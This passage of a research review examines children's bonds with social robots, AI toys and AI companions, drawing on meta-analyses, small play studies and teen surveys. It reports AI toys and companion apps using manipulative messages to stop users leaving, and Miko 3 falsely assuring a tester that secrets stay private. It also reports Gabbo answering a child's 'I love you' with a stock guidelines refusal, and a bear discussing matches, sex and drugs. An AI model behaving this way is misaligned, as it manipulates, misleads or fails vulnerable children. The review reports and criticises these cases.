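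Rabb and colleagues place strong and weak attachment on one scale. Strong attachment has all four markers to a high degree, and weak attachment has only some of them, or very little of each. They also ask what a figure must be able to do to produce each marker. A secure base, for instance, should be able to meet physical needs, supply knowledge, connect a person with others and be dependably available. A tutoring robot can supply knowledge, but it can't usually fetch a plaster or call a neighbour. Rabb and colleagues see only hints of a secure base in studies of robots, and less than with other kinds of attachment figure.

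De Freitas (2026) makes a much stronger claim about chatbots in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. He argues that users of AI companions show all four markers unusually strongly because a companion is responsive, seemingly empathetic and always available. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. In another, they expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. When Replika's maker removed a sexual role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and some wrote that they had lost their companion altogether.

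Almost all of this evidence comes from adults. The only data on minors come from a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 12% had used AI companions for emotional support and 18% to practise social interaction. The first figure is relevant to whether teenagers use companions as a safe haven, and the second is loosely relevant to whether they use them as a secure base. Neither figure measures how teenagers react to losing a companion, and none of the evidence covers children under 13. The Replika users had chosen a companion app and kept using it, so they were probably more inclined than most people to bond with one. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about, which suggests that fluent conversation is not enough to create a close bond.

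Even for adults, some of the evidence would count only as weak attachment on Rabb's scale. De Freitas counts keeping the app open at work as proximity maintenance, but many people also keep a music player open at work. He accepts that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. The evidence for mourning is stronger, because users distinguished mourning from disappointment.

His most useful idea for research on children may be that companions also appeal to the user's wish to give care. An audit of five companion apps found that all used manipulative messages when people tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Rabb and colleagues deliberately leave caregiving out of their framework, but it recurs in studies of children. Toddlers tucked QRIO in, families kept Luka charged, and children felt closer to robots that seemed younger than they were. Adults may differ.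 In an experiment that Mitchell and Jeon summarise, 60 adults reported more attachment to a NAO robot that looked after them than to one they looked after. A child who can't bear to switch off a needy robot may therefore feel responsible for it without relying on it for comfort. That responsibility could still be a burden, though whether such bonds harm children is a separate question.

### Soft toys, pets and imaginary companions

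Children bonded with things other than people long before robots existed. De Freitas compares AI companions with some of these things, and with people, on seven features he expects to strengthen a bond.

| Feature | Objects | Pets | People | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seems to understand feelings | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Available on demand | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
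| Seems to have an inner life | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affirms the person's feelings | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Unlikely to judge | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Prompts the person to give care | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

De Freitas's own evidence shows that people mourn a pet more than an AI companion. Simply adding up the features in the table would predict the opposite, so something else must matter too, perhaps years of shared life or a warm body.

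The table also suits adults better than children. It lists only one feature for objects, but a teddy bear is also unlikely to judge anyone, and a four-year-old who has decided that her bear is ill will nurse it all afternoon. The British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called such things transitional objects. In Rabb and colleagues' summary, children use a blanket or soft toy to cope with a caregiver not always being reliable, because the object is always there and completely under their control. A robot is less constantly available and harder to control, since it can run out of battery or say something the child doesn't like.

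Toddlers in San Diego ignored a teddy bear when they had a robot to play with, but the bear belonged to the nursery and the robot danced, so this doesn't show that children generally prefer robots to soft toys. A fairer comparison would be with a blanket the child has slept with since birth. One mother in Zhao and McEwen's study compared the robot Luka with her daughter's old blanket. The girl kept Luka on a shelf with her special toys, and said she didn't play with them all the time but liked knowing they were there. Children are also fond of newer AI toys such as Gabbo, but since they can bond with silent toys too, it is unclear in both cases whether talking adds anything to the attachment.

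Pets are the best-supported comparison. Rabb and colleagues cite research in which owners showed all four markers of attachment: they enjoyed being near their pets, turned to them for comfort, took on challenges more confidently because of them and grieved when they died. Many children with pets also get emotional support from them and practise caring for something that depends on them. A robot can imitate both giving support and needing care, but no long-term study has compared the same children's bonds with a robot and with their own pet.

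Children are in charge of their imaginary companions, as they are in other pretend play. Rabb and colleagues point out that deities and other symbols are always available because they exist in a person's mind. The same is true of an invisible friend, although they do not discuss imaginary companions. A child can let an imaginary companion go when she no longer needs it, whereas the children who owned a Moxie had no say in when it would stop talking.

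## Do social robots help children's social and emotional development?

On average, children who spend time with a social robot score somewhat better on social and emotional measures than children in comparison groups. But the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to how much any particular robot will help. A child can benefit from a robot without being attached to it. The benefit is worth more if it lasts and carries over to the child's interactions with other people, but few researchers have checked for either.

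### The average of 166 results

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children’s Social and Emotional Development* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which combined 166 results from 66 studies with 3,468 participants aged up to 18. The studies took place in non-clinical settings, such as schools and homes, and compared a social robot with an alternative, often a human teacher or another technology. The researchers converted each result to Hedges' g and averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise results.

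That average is 0.322 (95% confidence interval 0.157 to 0.486). If scores follow a bell curve, the average child in the robot group would score above about 63% of the comparison group, with a range of 56% to 69% across the interval. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. This does not mean that 63% of children benefited. The two groups' scores overlap heavily, and about 37% of the robot group would score below the comparison group's average.

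| What researchers measured | Results | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (managing feelings, empathy) | 6 | 0.887 | 0.298 to 1.475 |
| Social skills (communication, give and take) | 62 | 0.360 | 0.110 to 0.610 |
| Mood (happiness, fear, anxiety) | 44 | 0.278 | 0.076 to 0.480 |
| Identity (self-confidence, sense of agency) | 26 | 0.360 | −0.302 to 1.022 |
| Values (moral development) | 6 | 0.172 | −0.119 to 0.462 |
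| Thinking (problem solving, mental effort) | 22 | 0.143 | −0.477 to 0.732 |

The figure for emotion is the largest but also one of the least certain. It comes from only six results, and the true average could be anything from small to very large. The figure for social skills is lower but is based on ten times as many results.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the results by the robot's role. This was their only comparison in which the groups differed significantly.

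| Robot's role | Results | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches roles to suit the child | 3 | 1.048 | 0.522 to 1.574 |
| Teaching assistant | 6 | 0.834 | 0.609 to 1.058 |
| Tutor | 62 | 0.435 | 0.227 to 0.644 |
| Peer or companion | 70 | 0.317 | −0.019 to 0.654 |
| Teacher | 13 | 0.001 | −0.209 to 0.211 |
| Novice that the child teaches | 12 | −0.121 | −0.657 to 0.416 |

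The difference between the average effects of tutors and companions is well within chance, so the results don't show that tutors are better for social and emotional development, even though only tutors had a clear overall effect. The tutors' gains were also in thinking, values and identity, with no significant effect on emotion or social skills. Companions had significant effects on social skills (0.617, from 28 results), mood (0.397, from 18) and emotion (0.886, from three), but their overall effect was unclear because of the other outcomes. These finer breakdowns are less reliable because some rest on very few results. For example, novice robots appear to have harmed social skills by almost two standard deviations, but that estimate comes from only two results.

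Robots that used generative AI had an average effect of 0.474, compared with 0.307 for conventional ones. The difference is not significant, but with only 13 results for generative AI, only a very large difference could have been detected. Children with special needs gained slightly more than other children (0.385 against 0.280), which could also be due to chance. The paper's abstract reports larger effects in developed countries, but its results show smaller effects there (0.301, against 0.390 in developing countries), and this difference is not significant either.

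Zhang and colleagues did not sort the robots by how much emotion they displayed, so their meta-analysis can't show whether emotional expressiveness contributed to the benefit. The individual experiments that varied expressiveness mostly measured reactions during or soon after one session.

### How far to trust the average

The main problem is that the results differ so much. I², an estimate of the share of variation between results that is not explained by chance, is 90.7%, which is very high.

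The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the effect is negative. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.084. If the 166 results had roughly equal weight, each would have a variance of about 166 × 0.084², or 1.17. About 90.7% of that (1.06) would be real variation, so the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 1.03. If they followed a bell curve around the average of 0.322, more than a third would be below zero, meaning that the children in the comparison group did better. A few extreme results may account for much of this spread, so the share below zero could be smaller. Even so, a school that buys a robot because of the average effect may not see a benefit.

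When true effects differ this much, the usual way of averaging studies gives large ones hardly more weight than small ones. By the same rough estimate, a study of 200 children would get only about a sixth more weight than a study of 20.

Many studies also contributed several results. Zhang and colleagues merged some outcomes from the same children but acknowledge that a more advanced model would handle the remaining overlap better. Treating related results as separate evidence makes the confidence interval too narrow. If each of the 66 studies counted only once, with the same spread, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.58. The average would still be positive, but the benefit might be tiny.

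A larger worry is that 27 of the 66 studies had a high risk of bias in how they assigned children to groups. If a teacher picks the keener children to work with the robot, those children may do better for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues call the overall quality acceptable, but they did not recalculate the average without these studies or separate randomised trials from weaker designs. They found that removing any one study made little difference, but that check would not reveal a bias shared by 27 studies.

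The average is also hard to interpret because it combines different comparisons and outcomes. Doing better than a tablet is not the same achievement as doing better than a good teacher, but both raise the average. Some studies counted trust in the robot as a social outcome, so a child who only came to trust the robot more could appear to have developed socially. Cano and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis of their 105 studies because the children, robots, designs and outcomes varied too much. Their review covered somewhat different research, but the same objection applies here.

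These studies also may not have measured development, since many lasted a single session. Of the 118 results that Zhang and colleagues could sort by time spent with the robot, 30 involved about 13 minutes or less. Results from more than 90 minutes had the highest average (0.682), while those from 40 to 90 minutes averaged almost exactly zero. The researchers suggest that the benefit fades as the novelty wears off, then returns as children get to know the robot. But the four duration groups did not differ significantly overall, and they compared different studies rather than following the same children over time.

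An earlier meta-analysis produced an estimate twice as high. *Effects of Early Social Robot-Based Interventions for Social–Emotional Development in Children* (Xie and Lu, 2025) combined 38 results from 22 studies of children up to age eight. Zhang and colleagues report its average effect as 0.651, which would put the average child in the robot group above about 74% of the comparison group.

Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the younger age range, but their own data count against this. The average effect for children under about nine was 0.296, slightly smaller than for older children. Their other explanations are more convincing, namely that Xie and Lu focused on programmes meant to teach social and emotional skills, while the newer analysis also included studies that measured such skills indirectly. A robot designed to teach children about feelings may well have a larger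 effect than 0.322.

### Forty seconds before a vaccination

A robot can also help a child through a distressing moment without teaching her anything lasting. Researchers have tried this with children facing injections and other medical procedures, where fear is common and staff have little time.

For *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare*, Neerincx, Plat and De Graaf (2025) took an iPal robot to two group vaccination days in the Netherlands and analysed questionnaires from 225 children aged 8 to 12, most of them about nine. Each child met the robot in the queue, with a parent nearby. In one version, the robot taught "belly breathing", in which children put a hand on their belly and breathed in slowly through the nose and out through the mouth. In the other, it told children that they could choose which arm to use and should speak up if they were uncomfortable, then held its arms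 open for five seconds to offer a hug. Each version took about 40 seconds, and a one-minute video about vaccination followed.

The children rated how calm they felt on a five-point scale of smiley faces before meeting the robot and again after the injection. They also reported whether they had joined in or only watched. Average anxiety fell from 2.99 to 2.37 among those who joined in, but only from 2.92 to 2.85 among those who watched. The drop was largest for girls who joined in, from 3.39 to 2.38. Results for hugging and breathing did not differ significantly.

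Neerincx and colleagues conclude that taking part makes such a robot effective. But the children chose whether to take part, and those who hug a strange robot may be children who recover quickly anyway. Children who took part also said more often that they believed the robot, but they may have taken part because they already believed it. The comparison leaves out the third of the children who did not answer the question about taking part.

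The study also had no group without a robot. Most people feel calmer once an injection is over, so some of the fall in anxiety would have happened anyway. The children rated fear separately, and those results are harder to use because the published averages are inconsistent. The averages are all above 3 when the children are split by participation, but when they are split by sex, the averages are 2.60 for girls and 2.08 for boys.

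Neerincx and colleagues cite earlier studies that give stronger evidence that a robot can help, because they compared robots with usual care. In these studies, robots that distracted children during flu vaccinations reduced pain and distress more than usual care did. But a robot may not be necessary, because videos and interactive games also reduce children's anxiety before surgery, according to a review that they cite. A clinic choosing between a robot and a tablet would need a trial that compared the two, though the effect would only need to last through the procedure.

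### A month of games at home

Lasting effects matter much more when the aim is to teach a skill. *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018) tested whether autistic children aged 6 to 12 could practise a skill with a robot and then use that skill with a person. The researchers placed an early version of Jibo, a tabletop robot about 30 centimetres tall with animated eyes, in 12 homes for 30 days. No operator controlled the robot.

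The child, a caregiver and the robot played games on a touch screen for half an hour a day. In one game, the child saw a cartoon story and chose what a character was feeling. In another, the child and the caregiver took turns building a rocket while the other looked away, then explaining how to build the same one. The games became harder when a child got more than 75% of the answers right and easier when she got fewer than 25%. The robot also demonstrated how to share attention by making eye contact with the child, looking at the screen and then turning to the caregiver, to encourage the child to follow its gaze.

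The children did not appear to tire of the sessions, which averaged 27 minutes at the start of the month and 25 at the end. Caregivers' daily ratings of how easily the child engaged showed no trend.

The main test measured joint attention, the ability to share a focus with another person, for example by following their gaze. A researcher played with the child away from the robot and gave six prompts during the session, such as a greeting or a look towards something. Nine children had usable scores at all four time points.

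| When the children took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.89 |
| First day with the robot | 15.67 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.89 |
| 30 days after the last day | 18.22 |

The improvement during the month with the robot was statistically significant, and it appeared with a human adult, so the children had not merely learned to please a robot. A month later, about half of the gain had gone, and the score was no longer significantly higher than on the first day. With nine children, that doesn't prove that the benefit disappeared. But the first-day score was the lowest of the four, so measuring from it makes the gain look larger. Measured from the test a month before the robot arrived, the remaining gain was only 1.3 points.

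Scassellati and colleagues argue that the programme caused the improvement because the children had not improved in the month before it. This argument is reasonable, but weaker than a comparison with other children. The children had also taken the test twice before the last day, so practice may have raised their scores. Most importantly, the programme included much more than a robot, and the researchers accept that they could not measure the robot's contribution separately. A parent who spent half an hour a day playing the same games with a child without a robot might have achieved as much. Caregivers reported more eye contact and conversation by the end, but they had taken part in every session and had good reason to hope for a change.

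Randomised trials suggest that robot-assisted therapy for autistic children can work as well as existing methods. According to HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026), Daniel David and his colleagues ran two such trials with 69 and 63 young children. In the first, 12 robot-assisted sessions in a clinic worked as well as conventional treatment. Equal results would be useful if robots saved therapists time, but they do not show that the robot added anything. *A Scoping Review of the Use of Robotics Technologies*, which covers 19 studies of autistic children, found signs of improvement in skills such as shared attention and gesture. It also found little information on long-term outcomes and recommended more research on whether the skills last and carry over to other settings.

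### What happened when families put the robot away

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the skills autistic children practise with a robot carry over to people. The researchers recruited 40 autistic children aged five to nine whose families already owned Qrobot, a talking desktop penguin that tells stories, sets quizzes and plays games about emotions. They randomly assigned half of the families to keep using the robot as before and asked the other half to put it out of sight for eight weeks. If the robot had been teaching skills that children could use with people, those who kept using it should have done at least as well as the others.

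| Measure | Kept the robot: start → week 8 | Put it away: start → week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by guardian (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Interest in social contact, rated by guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Empathy, rated by guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Reading emotions from photographs of eyes, out of 28 | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |

The children who kept the robot became less anxious, while those who lost it became more sociable and better at reading emotions. One mother whose son kept the robot said he could answer its questions about emotions correctly but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. Guardians of children who lost the robot said some began to bring them picture books or tried to join other children at the playground. Some children asked for the robot at first, but the guardians did not report lasting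 distress, in contrast to the videos of children losing Moxie.

These results are a serious warning, but the differences are almost too large to believe. Interest in social contact rose by about 1.4 standard deviations in the eight weeks after families put the robot away. The other group's anxiety fell, which is also odd because those children kept using a robot they already had. Guardians knew which group they were in and supplied three of the four ratings, so their expectations may have influenced the answers. Those expectations can't directly explain the results of the photograph test, which the children completed themselves, so that test is the study's best evidence that something real changed.

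Of the 18 guardians who put the robot away and stayed in the study, 11 said they did more with their child afterwards, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine said the child spent more time with a tablet or television. Extra attention from parents may have produced the gains. If so, the robot had not necessarily held the children back, though it may have taken up time they would otherwise have spent with their families. Meng and colleagues did not record how long anyone used the robot, so they could not test this.

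The Qrobot trial seems to contradict the Jibo study, in which autistic children got better at interacting with people while they had a robot. The results may differ because most of Jibo's games included a caregiver and Jibo kept directing the child's gaze towards that person, whereas a child could use Qrobot alone. One boy took Qrobot into a corner when guests came. But Jibo also followed a structured programme, which Qrobot did not, and neither study compared the same robot with and without a parent taking part.

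## What happens when young children play with AI toys?

Young children are curious about AI toys and affectionate towards them, but the toys often mishear them, talk over them and fail to join in their pretend games. Researchers have watched only small groups of children play with these toys, for a couple of hours at most, so nobody knows how common these problems are or whether they do lasting harm.

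Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, cites an estimate that companies sold 22 million toys with some form of AI in 2025. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found only seven studies of such toys for children aged five and under, and little or no evidence on how the toys affect development or mental health. Spichak reports that all seven studies appeared between 2019 and 2022, before language models became widespread, and that the reading robot Luka was the only toy studied that families could buy.

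### Fourteen children and Gabbo

In spring 2025, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, Curio's talking soft toy, at children's centres in London. Each session lasted 6 to 15 minutes, according to the careers site AcademicJobs. The researchers then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk. They published their report in March 2026.

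Children hugged and kissed the AI toy Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. *A super-duper awesome pet*, which appears to describe the same sessions, adds that the children were curious about what the toy could perceive and wanted other people to join in.

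This affection is weak evidence of a bond. Children hug soft toys that can't talk, and the researchers didn't compare Gabbo with a silent version. Goodacre says the children may simply have had vivid imaginations. Fifteen minutes of play is also too short for the novelty to wear off.

The conversations often went wrong. Gabbo sometimes ignored children's interruptions or mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated. When a three-year-old said he was sad, it answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot," and asked what to talk about next. When a five-year-old said she loved it, it replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

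Goodacre worries that children may start taking their feelings to a toy instead of an adult, and get no comfort from either. That could happen at home, but these sessions can't show whether it does, because parents took part.

### From a child's voice to the toy's reply

An AI toy typically turns speech into text, passes the text to a language model, checks the model's reply against safety rules and reads it aloud. Any of these steps can fail. The published exchanges suggest where each conversation went wrong, though only the company's records could confirm it.

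The reply to the sad child probably began with a mistake in speech recognition, which is less reliable with young children's voices. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* reports that Gabbo misheard "I'm sad" as "you're sad". If so, "I'm a happy little bot" was a sensible reply to the misheard sentence. WIRED's *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys* (2026) describes what may be the same moment, but says that a parent told the child "You're sad" and Gabbo wrongly treated the remark as addressed to it. A person in the room would probably not have made either mistake, because she could have seen who was speaking and who looked unhappy, which a transcript doesn't show.

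In 2024, Nomisha Kurian, also then at Cambridge, called the wider problem an "empathy gap". She argued that language models can sound caring without understanding the feelings they respond to, and that children are especially likely to treat them as confidants. The sad exchange fits, but better speech recognition might have prevented it even if the model understood feelings no better. The exchange about love is a clearer example, because Gabbo's answer suggests that the system recognised the words but not what a five-year-old means by them.

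A safety filter probably caused that reply. A rule meant to stop a toy from joining in romantic talk could easily catch "I love you", and the child then hears a stock warning written for adults. Gibson told Dezeen that this may have been overcompensation. She doesn't think a toy should say it loves a child back, but it could call the remark sweet, explain that it has no feelings and offer a hug. TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* reports on another toy that told children "I can't help with killing you", which also looks like a refusal given at the wrong time.

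Interruptions failed because Gabbo's microphone didn't pick up sound while the toy was speaking, so anything the child said then was lost. Goodacre told WIRED that this disrupted games such as counting, where each player has to hear the other's number. The problem got worse when a parent joined in, because the toy couldn't keep track of turns in a three-way conversation.

Why Gabbo was so bad at pretending is harder to explain. The same kind of language model can write stories and play characters, as the animated panda Fluffo did, which counts against the theory that these models don't understand make-believe because they learn from text. Gabbo also managed one long pretend game, a rocket countdown in which it took turns with a child. Goodacre suspects that this worked because the toy had started the game. Or it may have worked because a countdown needs only words, whereas the failed games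 involved something Gabbo couldn't see or do, such as opening a present or holding a cushion.

The toy may also have been designed to answer honestly. When a child told Gabbo that it was time to sleep, it answered that it didn't sleep. Goodacre argues that a toy has to make clear that it is a computer without feelings, which she calls "relational integrity". The answer met that standard but spoiled the game. A person playing with a child can say "I'm only pretending" and carry on, and a toy would have to be able to do the same. It would also need to stop when a game could become dangerous. Kitty Hamilton, a British campaigner, asks what happens if a toy suggests that it and the child fly out of the window.

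### Older children lose patience

Older children in Seattle were much less gentle with Curio's toys. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Gabbo and two related toys, Grem and Grok. The three toys have different characters but the same conversational abilities.

At first the children treated the toys as new acquaintances and asked about their names, birthdays and favourite foods. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and a girl hugged it. She was later disappointed that the toy had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

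Then the toys failed to do what the children asked. They switched off when told "go to sleep" but not "go to bed", and one boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When children asked for music, the toys sometimes sent them to Curio's phone app, and two boys called this advertising. When one girl asked for a story, the toy stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today, so she shook it to find out whether it was awake. The children repeated themselves, raised their voices and banged on a toy's head.

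Some children began looking for the toys' weaknesses. One boy gave the toy harder and harder sums until it couldn't follow, then cheered. Another said it was "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". Children called the toys ugly, dumb and evil, and joked about throwing one into the ocean. When a boy kept saying that he wanted to kill Grok, the toy responded as if he were talking about "killing rocks" and suggested more play.

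Dangol and colleagues think that the hostility grew because the toys always answered it with friendliness or an apology, so the children learned that it had no consequences. The experiment with Robovie gives this some support, since many children took the robot's side when it protested. But those children were judging how an adult treated a robot, which is different from restraining their own hostility. Dangol's team had no toy that objected to insults, so they couldn't test whether an objection would have reduced the hostility, and it might instead have made the game more fun.

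Children also test robots and ordinary toys in this way. Dangol and colleagues cite observations of children hitting and shouting at a humanoid robot to see how it would react. Some of the harshest scenes in Seattle came from a task in which children drew to finish comic strips about an AI toy. All seven strips described a problem, such as a toy that revealed a child's secret or charged money to remember her friends. A boy who drew the toy in the bin was responding to a story in which it had betrayed him.

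### Why did the two groups behave so differently?

The studies differed in almost everything except the toy.

| | Cambridge study | Dangol and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 14, aged 3–5 | 8, aged 6–11 |
| Company | A parent | One or two other children and an adult |
| Time | One session of 6–15 minutes | Two sessions, each with a 45-minute activity |
| Toy | Gabbo | Gabbo, Grem or Grok |
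| After playing | Interview and drawing | Likes, dislikes, design ideas and comic strips |

Age is a more likely explanation for the difference than the toy itself, because both studies included Gabbo, although Curio may have updated the software in between. Three-year-olds can't give a toy an impossible sum, and older children have firmer expectations of what a machine should do. Two of the Seattle boys said Alexa responded faster and interrupted less than their toy.

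Playing in a group may have mattered as much as age, because children can make their friends laugh by insulting a toy. The Seattle children also had far more time to lose patience, and they were used to looking for faults because they belonged to KidsTeam UW, a group that regularly helps researchers design technology. A study that gave children of different ages the same toy, both alone and in groups, could separate these explanations.

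The contrast is also less sharp than the title of UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) might suggest. Some of the London children were frustrated too, and some of the Seattle children kept trying to make the toys work.

A larger study shows that hostility isn't the usual response at this age, at least in a classroom. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reports on 76 children aged seven to nine at five elementary schools. Over two weeks, each child created an AI version of a familiar toy by describing its purpose, personality and rules, then talked to it on a computer. Most gave their toys kind personalities and supportive roles. Teachers could make the system give false answers so that the children would encounter mistakes.

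When a toy didn't behave as expected, the children typically corrected it, kept trying and tested it again. Few went back to change its settings. These children were about the same age as many of the Seattle children, but a teacher led the activity and they had made the characters themselves. Xiao and colleagues cite research showing that young children value things they have made more than identical things made by someone else. Children may therefore be more patient with a toy they designed than with one that a company has given a name and a birthday.

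### Toys that don't want the child to leave

Unlike these researchers, consumer groups look for the worst things a toy might say to a child, usually with adults as testers. R.J. Cross of the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, told WIRED that Miko 3, a small robot with a screen, sometimes seemed upset when a tester wanted to leave, and suggested doing something else. Curio's Grok also tried to keep the conversation going when told "I want to leave".

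The New Statesman (2025) quotes two replies that the robot Miko 3 gave a researcher. When she said she had to go, it said that it really enjoyed being with her and would be there whenever she wanted to come back. Later she asked how it would feel if she went, and it answered, "I would feel very sad if you went away". The second reply is more troubling, but it answered a leading question. Because the researcher was an adult, these exchanges show what the robot can say, but not how often children hear such replies or whether they stay longer because of them.

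None of the 14 children in London encountered this behaviour, but that is little reassurance because they played with a different toy and the sample was small. If a toy did this to one child in ten, there would be a 23% chance that none of 14 children would encounter it (0.9¹⁴ = 0.23). Gabbo's reply about guidelines matters even though it was recorded with only one child, because one clear recording is enough to prove that a toy can fail in a particular way.

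Designers also face a dilemma over whether toys should express sadness or hurt. Dangol and colleagues ask whether toys should express discomfort when children are cruel to them, so that children learn where the limits are. But a toy with this ability could also act hurt when a child says goodbye, and Cross objects to toys that make children feel guilty about switching them off. Objecting to cruelty could help the child learn to treat others well, while sadness at a goodbye mainly keeps the toy in use.

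Attachment to a toy is riskier when the company charges for continued use. Common Sense Media (2026) found that some toys sold as constant companions allowed only 30 hours of free use a month. After that, a child who had grown fond of one could keep talking to it only if a parent paid.

Testers also found toys that encouraged unwarranted trust. When PIRG asked Miko 3 whether it would repeat what it heard, it said, "Your secrets are safe with me", but Miko's privacy policy allows the company to share data with third parties. In January 2026, WIRED reported that another toy company, Bondu, had left 50,000 chat logs exposed through a web portal. Children can't be expected to know this when they decide whether to tell a toy a secret.

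Some toys have said things unsuitable for children. In PIRG's tests, FoloToy's Kumma bear explained how to light a match and talked about sex and drugs. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the replies in its tests inappropriate, including some about self-harm. That percentage depends on what the testers asked, so an ordinary child might hear far fewer such replies.

The problem extends beyond one badly made bear. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reported that a plush rabbit marketed for toddlers had given sexualised answers and was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

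### What the makers say, and what parents hope for

Curio told WIRED that it welcomed independent research and that the technology was still improving on misunderstandings and limited imaginative play. That is a fair answer to some of the Cambridge findings, since a microphone that stays on while the toy talks would make counting games easier. The recordings also date from spring 2025, so newer toys may already pick up speech better. But even with better technology, someone still has to decide how a toy should respond to a child who loves it. Cross points out that a toy that works too well creates its own problems, because it becomes more convincing as a best friend.

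The company also says that its guardrails protect children and that parents can monitor conversations in its app, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Monitoring may help a parent notice that a child was upset, but usually only after the toy has answered. Miko told WIRED that it built its product for children aged 5 to 10 instead of adapting a general-purpose AI, and that parents can now switch off open conversation. Switching it off removes the risk of a bad reply, but it also removes a feature that is much of the reason for buying an AI toy.

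Many parents in the Cambridge study were keen on the toys. One said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." Most parents and educators thought that AI toys could help children learn to communicate, although many also worried about privacy and one-sided bonds. The early-years workers in *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* thought the toys might have a role in language learning but shouldn't act as friends. They also feared that any benefits would go only to families who could afford the toys. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of early-years workers said that the sector needed more guidance. AcademicJobs reports that 39 were surveyed, so this figure is at best a rough guide to opinion.

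The hope about language is reasonable but untested, since neither Goodacre and Gibson nor Dangol's team measured what children learned. To support it, Curio's website cites Fei Xu, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, who says that back-and-forth exchanges support children's early social, emotional and language development. But taking turns was one of the things Gabbo did worst, and a child who has to wait for a toy to finish and then repeat herself gets a poor version of the exchange Xu describes. One parent in London worried that using such a toy for long enough might change how a child talks.

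Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who fits children with cochlear implants, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot, but that they still have to learn to read in front of people. An AI toy might similarly help a shy child practise talking, as long as the child then talks to people too.

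## How do older children and teenagers use AI companions?

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. Depending on the survey, between one in eight and about two in five have talked to one about their feelings, and far fewer call one a friend or a partner. Most research on companions uses questionnaires sent to thousands of teenagers, unlike the studies of AI toys, which observed a few children playing. The survey results depend heavily on how the questions were worded.

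### Where the 72% comes from

Robb and Mann (2025) found in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. De Freitas's figures on minors come from the same survey.

Before answering, the teenagers read that companions are "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The examples were Character.AI and Replika, but ChatGPT and Claude also counted if used as companions. A fifteen-year-old who once asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend could reasonably have said yes to using a companion. *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that Michael Robb found the figure so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused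 companions with general chatbots.

Other answers in the survey support his suspicion. When Robb and Mann asked how teenagers used or saw companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program" and only 33% chose any social purpose. Teenagers could pick more than one social purpose, and 18% chose practising conversation or social skills, 12% emotional support, 12% role-play, 9% having a friend or best friend, and 8% flirting or romance. The 758 teenagers who had used a companion also named up to three reasons for using one. The most common were entertainment (30%), curiosity (28%) and advice (18%). Fewer than one in ten said companions made them feel less lonely.

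Even within this survey, answers depended on how the question was worded. Fewer than 10% of users gave practising social skills as a reason for using a companion. But when given a list of skills that included starting conversations and apologising, 39% said they had used a skill in real life that they had practised with a companion. The list may have reminded them of real practice, or led them to credit the companion with skills they already had.

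### Five ways to ask about feelings

Later surveys covered chatbots or AI in general. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of teenagers and their parents. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in three countries that included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot. Kamilla Bonnesen and her colleagues ran the largest survey, in Canadian schools, which the University of Ottawa describes in *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. The newest is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which included children as young as nine.

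| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17, spring 2025 | Using companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
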